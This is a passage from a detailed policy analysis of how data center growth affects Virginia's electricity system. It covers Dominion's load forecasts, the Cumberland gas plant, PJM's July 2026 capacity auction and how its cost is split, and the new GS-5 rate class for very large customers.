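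Dominion then checks the forecast against its contracts. In July 2025 it had 16.9 GW under service agreements and construction letters, just above the 16.6 GW forecast, and Blackwell concludes that these contracts support the forecast through 2045. This check is weaker than it looks because it compares contracted capacity with the power customers are forecast to use, a difference Blackwell stresses elsewhere in the same letter. Customers with 9.8 GW under service agreements had a peak demand of only 4 GW, or 41% of their contracted capacity. At that ratio, 16.9 GW of contracts would produce about 7 GW of demand, and Dominion would need about 40 GW of contracts to reach its forecast. The ratio should rise as customers fill their buildings, so 7 GW is probably too low, but the current contracts would cover the whole forecast only if customers eventually drew 98% of their contracted capacity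 when the system peaks.

Dominion's figure reaches PJM as a "large load adjustment", a request to change PJM's forecast to allow for unusually large customers. PJM forecasts demand for the whole Dominion zone, which includes the cooperatives that use Dominion's lines. In 2026 it lowered its forecast for the next few years but raised the longer-term one. Utility Dive gives these growth rates:

| Area | Period | Growth per year |
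|---|---|---|
| All of PJM | through 2036 | 3.6% (previously 3.1%) |
| Dominion's area | next 10 years | 5.4% |
| Dominion's area | next 15 years | 4.9% |

Demand in Dominion's area would rise 69% in 10 years at 5.4% annual growth, and double in 15 years at 4.9%. If the peak grows at the 10-year rate, it would rise by about 17 GW from 25 GW now. Dominion's own data center forecast adds less than 13 GW over two decades. The cooperatives probably account for much of the rest, since JLARC expected most data center growth in their territories.

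Dominion's chief executive told S&P Global that data centers now make up 27% of the company's demand in Virginia. The company expects them to account for half of its electricity sales by 2035, well above the 34% that BloombergNEF reportedly forecasts for PJM as a whole.

Dominion uses PJM's zone forecast to work out how much demand its own power plants must meet, according to Great Plains Institute's *Dominion Energy 2026 North Carolina and Virginia Integrated Resource Plan Stakeholder Engagement* (2026), a summary of a meeting about Dominion's long-term plan. Dominion supplied the data center part of PJM's forecast, so that forecast is not an independent check on Dominion's.

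PJM has considered stricter rules on which large loads a utility may include in its load forecast. Dominion Energy (2025) opposed them, arguing that leaving out real customers would harm transmission planning and worsen the shortage of power plants. It supported an outside "reality-check" and a standard form on which every utility would report both capacity and expected demand, which would at least make it obvious when a utility had confused the two.

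House Bill 892, which became law in April 2026, requires the SCC to open a case by March 1, 2027, on how Virginia's large utilities and all its cooperatives forecast demand for PJM. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 1077* (2026) requires the SCC to assess how accurate, consistent and transparent the forecasts are, and to determine whether utilities take account of customers' financial commitments and minimum payments.

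The most useful provision may be the one that lets the SCC demand anonymized data, so that an outside contractor can try to reproduce the forecasts and look for duplicate requests. If a developer asks both Dominion and a cooperative for the same 300 MW, the request could appear in both forecasts, and neither utility could easily tell alone. The review has not yet produced findings, and Dominion filed its next long-term plan without them.

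### The 20-year plan and household bills

An integrated resource plan is a utility's long-range forecast of demand and the power plants it might use to meet that demand. The SCC still rules separately on each plant in the plan. *Data center demand surges* (Locke, 2026) reports that Dominion's October 2026 plan projects electric bills could rise by more than $100 over 20 years as data center demand grows.

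If the $100 is a monthly increase, its significance depends on whether it includes inflation. If it does, the typical 2025 bill of about $150 would grow by about 2.6% a year, close to the usual rise in prices. If it doesn't, the bill would rise by two-thirds in real terms. In either case, data centers would not account for all of the increase. JLARC's highest estimate of their effect was $37 a month by 2040, in 2024 dollars, although that left out some of the transmission lines.

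Dominion's earlier filings show more clearly how much of its building is for data centers. The SCC ordered the company to recalculate its 2024 plan without new data centers, and Dominion Energy's *SCC Directed 2024 IRP Supplement* gives the result. Peak load would have risen only 7% in 15 years, from 17,353 MW in 2024 to 18,608 MW in 2039, according to Route Fifty's *Under pressure from the SCC, Dominion reveals the true cost* (2024). These figures are lower than the 25 GW record, probably because they cover only Dominion's own customers. Data center growth raised the company's projected spending by about 20%. Dominion did not calculate the effect on household bills.

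Dominion's utilities in Virginia and South Carolina plan to spend roughly $65 billion through 2030, Utility Dive reported. Transmission and distribution account for 45% of that, new gas plants for 18%, and solar and storage for 13%. How the SCC divides the cost of new lines could therefore matter as much to households as the choice between gas and solar.

The 2024 plan called for nearly 6 GW of new gas plants by 2036, along with renewable energy, including a 2.6 GW offshore wind farm that Dominion expects to complete in early 2027. The SCC accepted the plan only as "legally sufficient" and told the company to change its approach for the 2026 plan, according to Canary Media's *Virginia regulators rebuke Dominion’s long-term plan, but OK it anyway*.

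Glick, a critic of that plan, testified to the SCC that Dominion had set overly tight limits on how much solar and battery capacity its model could add. Glick modeled the same data center demand with more energy efficiency, renewables and long-duration storage, and found that customers would save about $1 billion over 15 years. That is small relative to Dominion's budget, but it suggests that the cleaner mix would cost no more, at least until the plan ends in 2039.

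In December 2026, Dominion also proposed 2,800 MW of solar and storage projects in eight localities, its largest such proposal so far, according to Heckt's *Dominion proposes largest-ever increase of solar and storage projects* (2026).

Many of the data centers in these forecasts may never open. Dominion's contracts offer some protection, because a developer that cancels after signing a construction letter has to repay what Dominion invested to serve it. This works well for a substation that serves one site, but much less well for a large power plant that serves the whole system and that no single customer ordered. Without new data centers, demand from Dominion's other customers would barely grow, so they could use little of the spare power. Dominion could sell it to the rest of PJM, which is short of supply, but the price would depend on how many other utilities had also overbuilt. Virginia's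 new minimum demand charges will cover part of the remaining risk.

### The Cumberland gas plant

In May 2026 Dominion announced a 3 GW gas plant on the James River in Cumberland County, which has about 10,000 people. Ouzts reports in *Virginia kept its climate law. Dominion sees a loophole* that only one gas complex now running in the United States is larger. The combined-cycle plant would use waste heat from its gas turbines to generate more electricity, and Dominion intends to run it around the clock. The county's supervisors approved the local permit in October, according to Enerdata's *Dominion Energy secures local permit for a 3 GW CCGT project* (2026). Dominion still needs an air pollution permit and the SCC's approval, and it says these reviews could last into 2028. The plant could open in 2033 at the earliest, too late for any of the 25 GW of requests with connection dates up to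 2031. Its entire output would cover little more than one month of new requests.

The project conflicts with the Virginia Clean Economy Act of 2020, which requires Dominion to supply only carbon-free electricity by 2045. Until then, the company may not build new fossil-fuel plants unless it has met its energy-efficiency targets and can show that cleaner options would cost more, according to Canary Media. But the SCC can waive these rules if it finds that grid reliability is at risk. The law also allows gas plants to run past 2045, case by case, if they are needed for reliability.

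Dominion has already used this exception once. In November 2025 the Virginia State Corporation Commission approved a 944 MW gas plant in Chesterfield County after Dominion said the plant was needed to avoid unacceptable threats to reliability. Opponents appealed, and Bacon's Rebellion's *Gas Plant Approval's Appeal Tests VCEA, Environmental Justice Law*, an opinion piece in favor of both plants, treats the case as a test of the act itself. A ruling that narrowed the exception would make Cumberland much harder to approve.

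Dominion argues that the state needs the Cumberland plant to avoid power shortages and that no cheaper carbon-free option would be as reliable. The argument has some merit, because data centers need power around the clock, while solar panels produce nothing after dark and batteries can only supply power that other plants have generated. The company has also become more pessimistic about the 2045 deadline. In its October 2025 plan, it saw no viable way to close its gas plants by then and still meet demand, WHRO (2025) reported. The version of the plan that closed them relied on many small nuclear reactors and two full-sized ones.

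Opponents answer that Dominion chose gas before looking seriously at anything else. It announced the plant in May and asked for competing proposals only in July, with bids due in mid-December. It accepts only "dispatchable" sources, meaning ones it can turn on when needed, and its definition includes gas and nuclear but not batteries. Emma Clancy of the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that opposes the plant, told Ouzts that a comparison of those two is almost certain to favor gas. The bidding therefore cannot show that gas is cheaper than a mix of renewables and storage, which the act requires Dominion to prove unless the SCC waives the rule.

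The law center and another nonprofit, Appalachian Voices, hired a consultant to model that mix. Using Dominion's demand forecast and the 2045 deadline, the consultant found that the cheapest combination had more nuclear, solar, wind and batteries than Dominion planned, and no new gas. This is the best evidence against the plant, but it depends on new reactors that could easily be late. The storage is more likely to arrive on time, because a 2026 law raised Dominion's mandatory target for short-duration batteries to 16 GW by 2045, more than five times the old target.

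The two sides also disagree about how long the plant would run. If it opened in 2033 and closed in 2045, it would run for 12 years. According to Canary Media's *Dominion Energy’s latest plan sidesteps Virginia’s 2045 clean power goal*, Dominion assumed in its 2024 plan that customers would pay off a new combined-cycle plant over 36 years, even if the law required the plant to close after eight. If Dominion spread Cumberland's cost evenly over 36 years, two-thirds would still be unpaid in 2045. Customers could then be paying for a closed plant, or for converting it to run on hydrogen made with clean power, a fuel that is expensive and scarce.

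A Dominion spokesperson, asked about closing or converting the plant, mentioned neither option and said the company would ask the SCC for permission to keep its gas plants running if the grid still needed them. Nate Benforado of the Southern Environmental Law Center argues that by then approval could be a foregone conclusion. The SCC would find it hard to close a working 3 GW plant that customers were still paying for, so its decision on whether to allow construction may largely determine whether the plant stays open in 2045.

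## The PJM capacity auction of July 2026

PJM uses its load forecast, including the data center figures that Dominion supplies, to decide how much power plant capacity to buy. In July 2026 it bought less than it needed for the second auction in a row, even though it paid the highest price its rules allow. The auction covered June 2028 through May 2029, so Virginians will start paying for it in mid-2028. This year's capacity price, set in an earlier auction, is almost the same.

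### How the auction works

Plants that win in the auction must be ready to run whenever the grid needs them during the delivery year.

PJM first forecasts peak load across its territory. The figures in its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) imply a forecast of about 166 GW. PJM then adds a 20% reserve, which should limit power shortages to one every ten years.

No plant is certain to run when the grid is under most strain, so PJM counts only the share of each plant's capacity that it expects to have at those times. For the average plant that is about 78%, which gives the amount PJM needs:

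166 GW × 1.20 × 0.783 = 156 GW

Some utilities meet this requirement with their own plants and contracts and stay out of the auction. They covered 10.9 GW for 2028/29. PJM tries to buy the rest from plant owners and from customers who promise to cut their electricity use when asked.

Each owner offers an amount of capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. The auction clears where the offers meet PJM's demand curve, which sets a high price when capacity is scarce and a low one when it is plentiful, so the total PJM buys can differ from 156 GW. Every accepted plant gets the same price, even if its owner offered a much lower one. PJM can set a higher price in an area that cannot import enough power, and it treats Dominion's territory as one such area, but in July the price was the same everywhere.

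Since the July 2025 auction, the price has also had a cap and a floor. They came from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, and originally covered two auctions. FERC extended them in April 2026 to limit price swings while PJM works on broader reforms, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). They now cover four auctions, and the July 2026 auction was the third.

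### The July 2026 result

PJM (2026) announced on July 14 that the auction price had reached the cap of $325 per megawatt-day. PJM bought 138.3 GW, which at that price costs $16.4 billion for the year. Even with the capacity of utilities that supply themselves, the region was 6,831 MW below its requirement.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total | Reserve target | Reserve secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
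| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.7% |

PJM would still have 14.7% more capacity than its forecast peak, so the shortfall does not mean that it expects blackouts in 2028. But it would have less spare capacity to draw on if a heat wave or cold snap coincided with plant failures.

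PJM bought 3.7 GW more capacity than in the previous auction, which makes supply look healthier than it is. Most of the increase came from PJM counting a larger share of existing plants' capacity, and from owners offering plants they had held back before. New plants and upgrades added only 525 MW, while the forecast peak rose by about 1,375 MW. New capacity has fallen steeply over three auctions, from 2,668 MW to 774 MW and then 525 MW, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*.

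The price was 11 times the 2024/25 level but attracted little new supply, partly because PJM held the auction only 23 months before the delivery year, too late for an owner to start planning a large plant. PJM normally holds the auction three years ahead, but it is catching up after delays. In its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, PJM also blamed the first shortfall on supply-chain problems and a surge in data centers. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors are wary because nobody knows how many data centers will arrive or what PJM's rules will be in a few years.

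The cap may discourage investors, as PJM acknowledges, but it barely changed how much capacity PJM could buy in July. When PJM simulated the auction without the cap and floor, the price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and the total rose to $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than the actual result. PJM would have gained only 77 MW, and nearly all of the extra money would have gone to plants that were already in the auction. The simulation used the offers that owners actually made, though, and they might have offered more capacity if they had expected a higher price.

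Owners did not cause the shortfall by keeping plants out of the auction. Only 193 MW of the capacity required to take part did not, down from 809 MW in the previous auction. PJM limits what existing plants can ask because supply is tight enough that owners could otherwise raise the price by asking for more.

### How much of the cost comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38%, to data centers. Its president, Joseph Bowring, gave that figure by email before the company had published its full analysis, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Bowring attributed $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions, or 46%, to data centers.

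The monitor calculates such figures by taking existing and forecast data centers out of PJM's peak load forecast, clearing the auction again and comparing the two totals. Monitoring Analytics (2025) told FERC in a complaint that data centers had raised the total for 2026/27 by $7.27 billion, or 82%. Without them, the auction would have cost about $8.9 billion instead of $16.1 billion.

A small amount of added demand can raise total costs a lot because it can raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys. Suppose a grid needs 100 units of capacity, 10 of them for data centers. Owners offer 90 units at $50 or less and the last 10 at $200. With the data centers, the price is $200 and the total is $20,000. Without them, the price is $50 and the total is $4,500. The monitor's method would attribute the $15,500 difference to the data centers. Other customers would pay $18,000 instead of $4,500.

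Suppose the grid in the same example also had 10 units of air conditioning. Removing those instead would also save $15,500, and the two savings would add up to $31,000, more than the auction's total cost. The auction would therefore have been much cheaper without data centers, but this method cannot divide the cost into 38% caused by data centers and 62% caused by something else. Households also do not pay the full $6.3 billion, since data centers pay part of it.

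The share of capacity costs that the market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes to data centers has fallen with each auction, from 63% for 2025/26 to 45%, about 40% and now 38%. This does not mean that data centers matter less, because the price cap lowers the actual cost and therefore narrows the gap between it and what the auction would have cost without data centers. Monitoring Analytics told FERC that its 2026/27 figure would have been higher without the cap.

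The monitor has sometimes gone further than its figures support. In a June 2025 report, it blamed the tight market "almost entirely" on data centers, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. Taking $6.3 billion off the July 2026 total still leaves $10.1 billion, more than four times the cost of the 2024/25 auction. For 2025/26, PJM also began using a stricter method to decide how much of each plant's capacity to count, and Dominion's territory, which had previously met its requirement outside the auction, rejoined the auction. The monitor's 2025 annual report is more careful, giving its data center figures while "holding aside all the other issues" (Monitoring Analytics, 2026).

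PJM has criticized the monitor's reruns before, in a dispute over auction rules rather than data centers. PJM (2024) argued that the monitor had ignored some of its own recent recommendations, and that under different rules the price for 2025/26 would have reached the cap everywhere. The results of a rerun, including the data center figures, depend on what the analyst decides to change.

The strongest challenge from the industry comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI chips and data centers and sells energy data to companies. In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros blame higher bills mainly on PJM's auction design and its modeling of supply and demand. They spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

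The monitor had already called a simpler version of this argument, that high prices merely reflect supply and demand, misleading because the new demand comes from data centers rather than ordinary growth. That reply does not address errors in PJM's model. But both sides could be largely right, because when supply is this tight, a few gigawatts of data centers and a few gigawatts of unnecessary reserves would each raise the price sharply. For the same reason, it would be wrong to add the $12 billion to the monitor's figures or subtract it from them.

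Many of the data centers in the forecast don't exist yet. The monitor found that forecast data center load alone raised revenue from the 2025/26 auction by 115%, according to RTO Insider. If those forecasts are too high, customers are paying for plants to serve data centers that may never open.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's official advocate for utility customers, made that case while PJM was preparing its 2026 forecast. Utilities had asked PJM to include 32 GW of new data center load by 2028. The office's *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) estimates that a 1 GW data center costs about $30 billion to build, so all 32 GW would take about $960 billion of investment in PJM's territory alone. The office also noted that the requests roughly equaled forecasts of data center growth for the entire country. PJM lowered its near-term forecast for 2026,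 but utilities have since cut their figures again.

### What the price means for a household

The auction price is per megawatt per day, which is hard to relate to a household bill. Over a year it comes to:

$325 × 365 = $118,625 per megawatt, or about $119 per kilowatt

PJM needs about 0.94 kW of counted capacity for each kilowatt of peak load. If a household uses 3 kW more when the grid is at its peak, perhaps because it has added air conditioning, the extra capacity therefore costs about $28 a month. At the 2024/25 price, it would have cost less than $3 a month.

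The monitor's figure gives a rough idea of how much of this comes from data centers. If the same amount of capacity had cost $10.1 billion in the July auction, the price would have been about $200 per megawatt-day, and the household's 3 kW would have cost about $11 a month less. The true saving would be smaller, because PJM would have bought less capacity without data centers, so the same $10.1 billion would mean a higher price per megawatt.

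Most Dominion customers' bills will change much less than the auction price did, because Dominion owns power plants. It buys capacity for its customers, but its plants also sell capacity at the same price. If it needed 100 MW and owned 85 MW, its net cost would be the price of 15 MW. PJM likewise says that customers will pay less than the $16.4 billion in total, because many utilities have their own plants or long-term contracts.

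This protection covers the demand that Dominion's plants can already meet. If demand in the example grew to 110 MW and Dominion built nothing, it would have to buy another 10 MW at the full price, and its outside purchases would rise from 15 MW to 25 MW. Data centers are the main reason Dominion's demand is growing, so its customers will become more exposed to the auction unless the company builds plants as fast as data centers arrive. Customers would also pay for those plants through their rates, whatever the auction price.

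The 38% figure also covers only capacity, which is one part of the cost of wholesale power, and applies to a year that has not begun. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor attributed 9% of all PJM wholesale costs so far in 2026 to data center load. Total wholesale costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion, so data centers accounted for about $5 billion.

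### Getting new power plants built

PJM is working through a backlog of plants waiting to connect to its grid. It studies new applications in groups under a faster process, and is working with Google's Tapestry project to shorten the studies with AI. FERC also approved a temporary fast track for up to 10 large projects that have a state's support and are ready to build. FERC's order (2026) records PJM's view that the balance of supply and demand was worsening faster than before.

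These changes can't do much for 2028, because developers still have to order equipment and build the plants. To find supply sooner, PJM also plans a one-time emergency purchase, called a reliability backstop. Its rules require one after three auctions in a row fall more than a percentage point below the reserve target. Only two have, but the board decided not to wait for a third. It rejected a plan to let utilities volunteer to buy a share of the capacity, because they might not volunteer for enough to cover the shortfall (PJM, 2026).

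PJM's plan, filed with FERC on July 31, offered new plants contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, according to the American Public Power Association. Long contracts address investors' fear that today's high prices won't last. But the maximum contract price is 71% above the July auction price and almost the same as the price in PJM's simulation without the auction cap. Buying the whole shortfall at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year, and customers could still be paying in the 2040s.

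The Joint Consumer Advocates argue that a utility that serves no new data centers should not have to pay for capacity that other utilities' data centers need. PJM responds that states must shield their own customers, as Howland reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026). In Virginia, that would be the SCC's job.

On September 29, FERC accepted the proposal for this part of the plan but suspended it for five months. It opened a hearing on how to divide the cost, what collateral buyers must post and what happens when a transmission owner leaves PJM, and it encouraged PJM to file a new version, according to Troutman Energy Report. Howland wrote in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026) that PJM had to postpone taking offers, which it had intended to start the next day, and that FERC's chair called the situation a "mess".

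American Electric Power, whose subsidiary serves part of Virginia, has threatened to leave PJM. If a utility that large left after PJM had signed 15-year contracts, the remaining utilities might have to cover its share of the cost, and Dominion's customers could pay more without using more power.

By November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM's emergency purchase might be as small as 630 MW instead of 6,800 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the July ceiling price, 630 MW would cost about $128 million a year. The lower forecasts are good for reliability, but they also suggest that much of the shortfall in July came from data centers that utilities no longer expect by 2028.

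### Making data centers wait or switch off

PJM could also close the gap by limiting demand. The monitor proposed making data centers wait in a queue until the grid had enough plants and lines to serve them, and filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM has the authority to do this. RTO Insider reported that PJM called the complaint an attempt to restrict its options while it was still designing its own plan, and that FERC denied the complaint.

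PJM's own plan would have let data centers connect without waiting, but those that had not arranged matching new generation would have had to cut their use when supply ran short. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM therefore has no general power to hold data centers back or to treat them differently from other customers in a shortage.

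In June, FERC ordered PJM and other grid operators to fix their rules on connecting data centers (Sorg and Paullin, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026). PJM responded in November with a proposal to study new data centers and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). This could show earlier whether an area has enough supply for a data center, but it would not add supply.

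On September 1, 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy issued an order that lets PJM call on backup generators as a last resort before or during the most severe level of grid emergency. These generators could help PJM through a few difficult hours, but they do not replace the capacity it failed to buy.

Bowring wants to take data centers out of the main auction. They would contract for their own new plants, and PJM would hold separate auctions with 15-year contracts for those that could not. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Bowring argues they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone in the main auction pays the same price. A separate auction would fix this for new data centers, and households would no longer pay for forecasts that turn out to be wrong.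 It would do less about existing data centers, whose demand is part of the reason the market is tight.

The matter is urgent because PJM scheduled its next regular auction, which covers 2029/30, for December 2026, and it usually doesn't finish its new load forecast until February. In August the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked PJM to prevent excessive prices, citing its new checks on data center forecasts and the fact that projects were finding it harder to get local approval. In November the monitor and consumer advocates from several states asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. Howland reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) that they warned going ahead could unnecessarily cost consumers billions of dollars and threaten reliability.

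Delaying the auction would set back PJM's effort to return to holding auctions three years ahead, and would give owners even less time to build before June 2029. But an auction in December would probably rely on a forecast that utilities have already cut. It is also the last auction that the current price cap covers.

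## Virginia's separate electricity rate for very large users

The SCC decides how Dominion divides its own costs among its customers, though it cannot change PJM's prices. In November 2025 it approved a new rate class, GS-5, for Dominion's largest customers, effective January 1, 2027. Until then, most of Dominion's data centers share the GS-4 class with factories and other big businesses.

### What GS-5 customers must pay

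A customer falls under GS-5 if it uses or has contracted for at least 25 MW at one site and has a load factor of at least 75%. Few businesses other than data centers use so much power so steadily. A 2026 law allowed those few to stay on their old rates if they had at least 200 workers in manufacturing, other industrial work or warehousing.

The Virginia State Corporation Commission's order requires customers that sign a service agreement from 2027 on to commit to 14 years. They can spend up to four of those years ramping up to their full demand. They must post collateral of $1.5 million per MW, which Dominion returns in 14 yearly installments. A customer with strong credit can post up to 70% less. A customer that leaves early owes an exit fee equal to its minimum charges for the remaining years, unless another customer takes over the capacity.

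The minimum demand charges cover 85% of contracted demand for transmission and distribution, and 60% for generation. Suppose a data center contracts for 300 MW and uses only 100 MW:

Wires: 300 MW × 0.85 = 255 MW
Generation: 300 MW × 0.60 = 180 MW

The customer pays for 255 MW of wires and 180 MW of power plants. If it used 280 MW instead, it would pay for 280 MW of both, because the minimums apply only when a customer uses less. Its collateral would be $450 million, or $135 million if it qualified for the full credit reduction. By comparison, the deposit for Dominion's first engineering study is $250,000.

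With three years' notice, a customer can cut its contracted demand by 20% at no cost, and by another 30% if it finds someone to take the capacity. The data center in the example could therefore drop to 240 MW without finding anyone, which would lower its minimums to 204 MW for wires and 144 MW for generation.

Customers that sign before 2027 avoid the 14-year term and the new collateral rule. That is a large group, since Dominion had more than 12 GW of data center capacity under final service contracts by October 2026. The minimum charges also apply to earlier contracts, exempting only customers that Dominion served before 2016. Since data centers drew only about 41% of their contracted capacity at the 2025 peak, many could pay for power they don't use. The SCC is letting customers lower their contracted demand once, without penalty, before the rate takes effect. If they do, Dominion will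 have a much better idea of how much power they need.

### How well it protects against stranded costs

GS-5's main purpose is to protect other customers from stranded costs, the cost of equipment built for demand that never arrives or later disappears. JLARC had recommended in 2024 that the legislature require Dominion to plan for this risk.

In the example, if Dominion had built plants for all 300 MW, the data center would pay for 180 MW. Other customers would pay for the remaining 120 MW, less whatever Dominion earned by selling the spare power. But Dominion tries not to build for the full request. It told JLARC that if data centers in an area requested 2,000 MW but it expected them to use only 1,000 MW, it would build transmission for 1,000 MW. If it plans power plants the same way, a 60% minimum should cover most of what it builds.

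The contract's length is a bigger weakness. Dominion's 2024 plan assumed that customers would pay off a new gas plant over 36 years. If a data center left after 14 years, about 61% of the plant's cost would still be unpaid. Customers that stay longer continue to owe the minimum charges, but the exit fee covers only the contract term.

The collateral is close to the cost of serving a new data center, at least at older prices. *The Load Factor Effect* (Ahern, Alberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each kilowatt of data center demand requires 1.2 kW of gas plant at $1,032 per kW, plus $300 of transmission. The total is about $1,540, compared with $1,500 of collateral. But the gas plant price comes from a 2018 dataset, and a customer with excellent credit might post only $450. The study also reports that GS-5 would let Dominion recover "the majority" of stranded costs in the worst case,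 which would still leave some for other customers to pay. The data center company CloudHQ funded the study and had no obvious reason to understate the protection.

GS-5 is stricter for data centers that stay connected but buy their power elsewhere. Virginia lets very large customers choose another supplier, which leaves Dominion's remaining customers to pay for its plants. Dominion estimated in 2024 that if every eligible customer switched, more than $600 million a year in costs would shift to the others, or about $150 per household. New GS-5 customers must pay the minimum generation charge no matter who supplies their power. The SCC reasoned that Dominion has to build plants for these customers years ahead, in case they want its power. Customers that were already buying elsewhere at the start of 2025 are exempt.

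Dominion also sells power to some large customers at wholesale prices instead of its standard rate. If wholesale power became much cheaper for a long time, these customers would pay less toward Dominion's own plants. The SCC's staff and Dominion agreed that this could shift costs to other customers if too many signed up. The SCC told Dominion to keep enrollment within the amount of power it has to buy on the market anyway, but did not set a fixed cap.

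None of this applies to the cooperatives, where JLARC expected an increasing share of data center growth. It found that data centers could account for at least 80% of electricity sales at three of them by 2030. One cooperative estimated that a week of power for 4,000 MW of data centers would normally cost $20 million to $40 million, but could exceed $100 million in a price spike like the one during a major winter storm in 2022. If a data center didn't pay, the other members would have to, and a large enough bill could bankrupt the cooperative. Some cooperatives already require weekly payments and collateral, but others told JLARC that their legal tools were not strong enough.

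### The Ohio tariff

Ohio Power's terms for large customers cut its pipeline by more than half, which is the best available evidence of what GS-5 might do to speculative requests. BloombergNEF reviewed connection policies in 17 markets and found stronger evidence for financial commitments like these than for rules that only require a project to be well advanced.

| | GS-5 in Virginia | Ohio Power, as proposed in 2024 |
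|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Customers of 25 MW or more with a load factor of at least 75% | Data centers over 25 MW |
| Length of commitment | 14 years | At least 12 years |
| Minimum payment | 85% for wires, 60% for generation | 85% of the energy they expect to need |
| Effect on requests | Not yet in force | More than 30 GW fell to 13 GW |

The two sets of terms are similar, but I would not expect Dominion's queue to shrink as quickly.

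Dominion's customers take on GS-5's obligations only when they sign a service agreement, the last of three contracts. A developer can still hold an early place in the queue by paying only for an engineering study. Some will probably drop out before the service agreement because they know the obligations are coming, but GS-5 does not force them to.

### What each side wanted

The SCC approved GS-5 largely as Dominion had proposed it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CloudHQ and the Data Center Coalition took part in the case. The coalition won the one-time chance to lower contracted demand. Some parties wanted to base the minimums on a rolling 12-month average, which would have softened the effect of a few unusual months. The SCC refused but allowed exemptions for planned maintenance. Appalachian Voices, on the other side, won extra exit fee provisions to keep customers from getting around the minimums.

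Data center companies and household advocates took similar positions on Dominion's profits. Every customer pays for Dominion's return on equity, which is the profit that the SCC lets it earn on its shareholders' money.

| Party | Recommended return on equity |
|---|---|
| Dominion | 10.4% |
| SCC staff | 9.8% |
| Consumer Counsel, part of the attorney general's office | 9.25% or 9.5%, depending on how Dominion finances itself |
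| Data Center Coalition | 8.9% |
| Clean Virginia, an advocacy group | 6.01% |

The SCC chose its staff's figure. Dominion's proposals would have added $14.73 to a typical household's monthly bill in 2026 and another $4.84 in 2027. The SCC approved increases of $11.24 and $2.36 instead. Many members of the public told the SCC that the increase was meant to subsidize data centers. The SCC replied that Dominion also faces inflation and higher labor and material costs, and that the law entitles the company to recover reasonable costs.

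### Whether data centers pay their share

JLARC's 2024 finding that data centers covered their costs applied to the rates then in force and is now mainly of historical interest. The evidence in the SCC's 2025 case was less favorable to data centers. Dominion calculated its return from each customer class at the end of 2024, which is the revenue left after costs as a percentage of the investment serving that class. It earned 6.28% on the customers that will move to GS-5 and 20.75% on those staying in GS-4. On transmission alone, it earned 3.01% and 22.41%. Only outdoor lighting produced lower returns than the future GS-5 customers. By Dominion's accounting, data centers were contributing much less toward its profits than other large businesses.

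These returns depend on how Dominion divides the cost of plants and lines that everyone uses. Its method, called average and excess, considers both each class's average use and how far its peak rises above that average. Households use much more electricity at some times than at others, so Dominion assigns them a large share of the cost. According to Dominion figures that Ahern and colleagues used, households used 37% of the energy in 2023 but were assigned 51% of the costs, while the GS-4 class used 29% and was assigned 18%.

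*The Path to Affordable Power* (Gonzalez and Wilson, 2026), a paper for Clean Virginia, argues that this shifts too much of the cost to households. The method has a sound basis, because a utility has to build for its peaks and households contribute heavily to them. But it was better suited to a system that was hardly growing. Data centers are now the main reason Dominion needs new plants, and the method does not account for who caused the growth. The SCC has ordered Dominion to prepare three alternatives for its next rate review, in 2027. One would give weight to each class's demand during the system's peak hour in at least six months. That would probably assign more of the cost to data centers, whose demand stays high in every month.

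Gonzalez and Wilson are less convincing on how far bills have risen. They note that a typical Dominion bill rose 65.5%, from $90.59 in 2007 to $149.92 in 2025. But by their own figures, Dominion's rates rose 63% through 2024 while overall prices rose 51%, so rates rose only about 8% after inflation. Almost all of the bill's rise came from separate charges for fuel and for projects such as offshore wind, solar and coal ash cleanup. Data centers may have contributed to some of these charges, but the total increase does not measure their effect.

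Ahern and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about data centers. They work for E3, a consultancy that also modeled the grid for JLARC. They estimate that Dominion's 2023 rates would have cost a typical household about $2 more a month without 1.6 GW of data center growth. In their middle case, the growth cost Dominion $704 million, while the utility's cost allocation assigned $763 million to data centers. The extra $59 million helped pay for the existing system.

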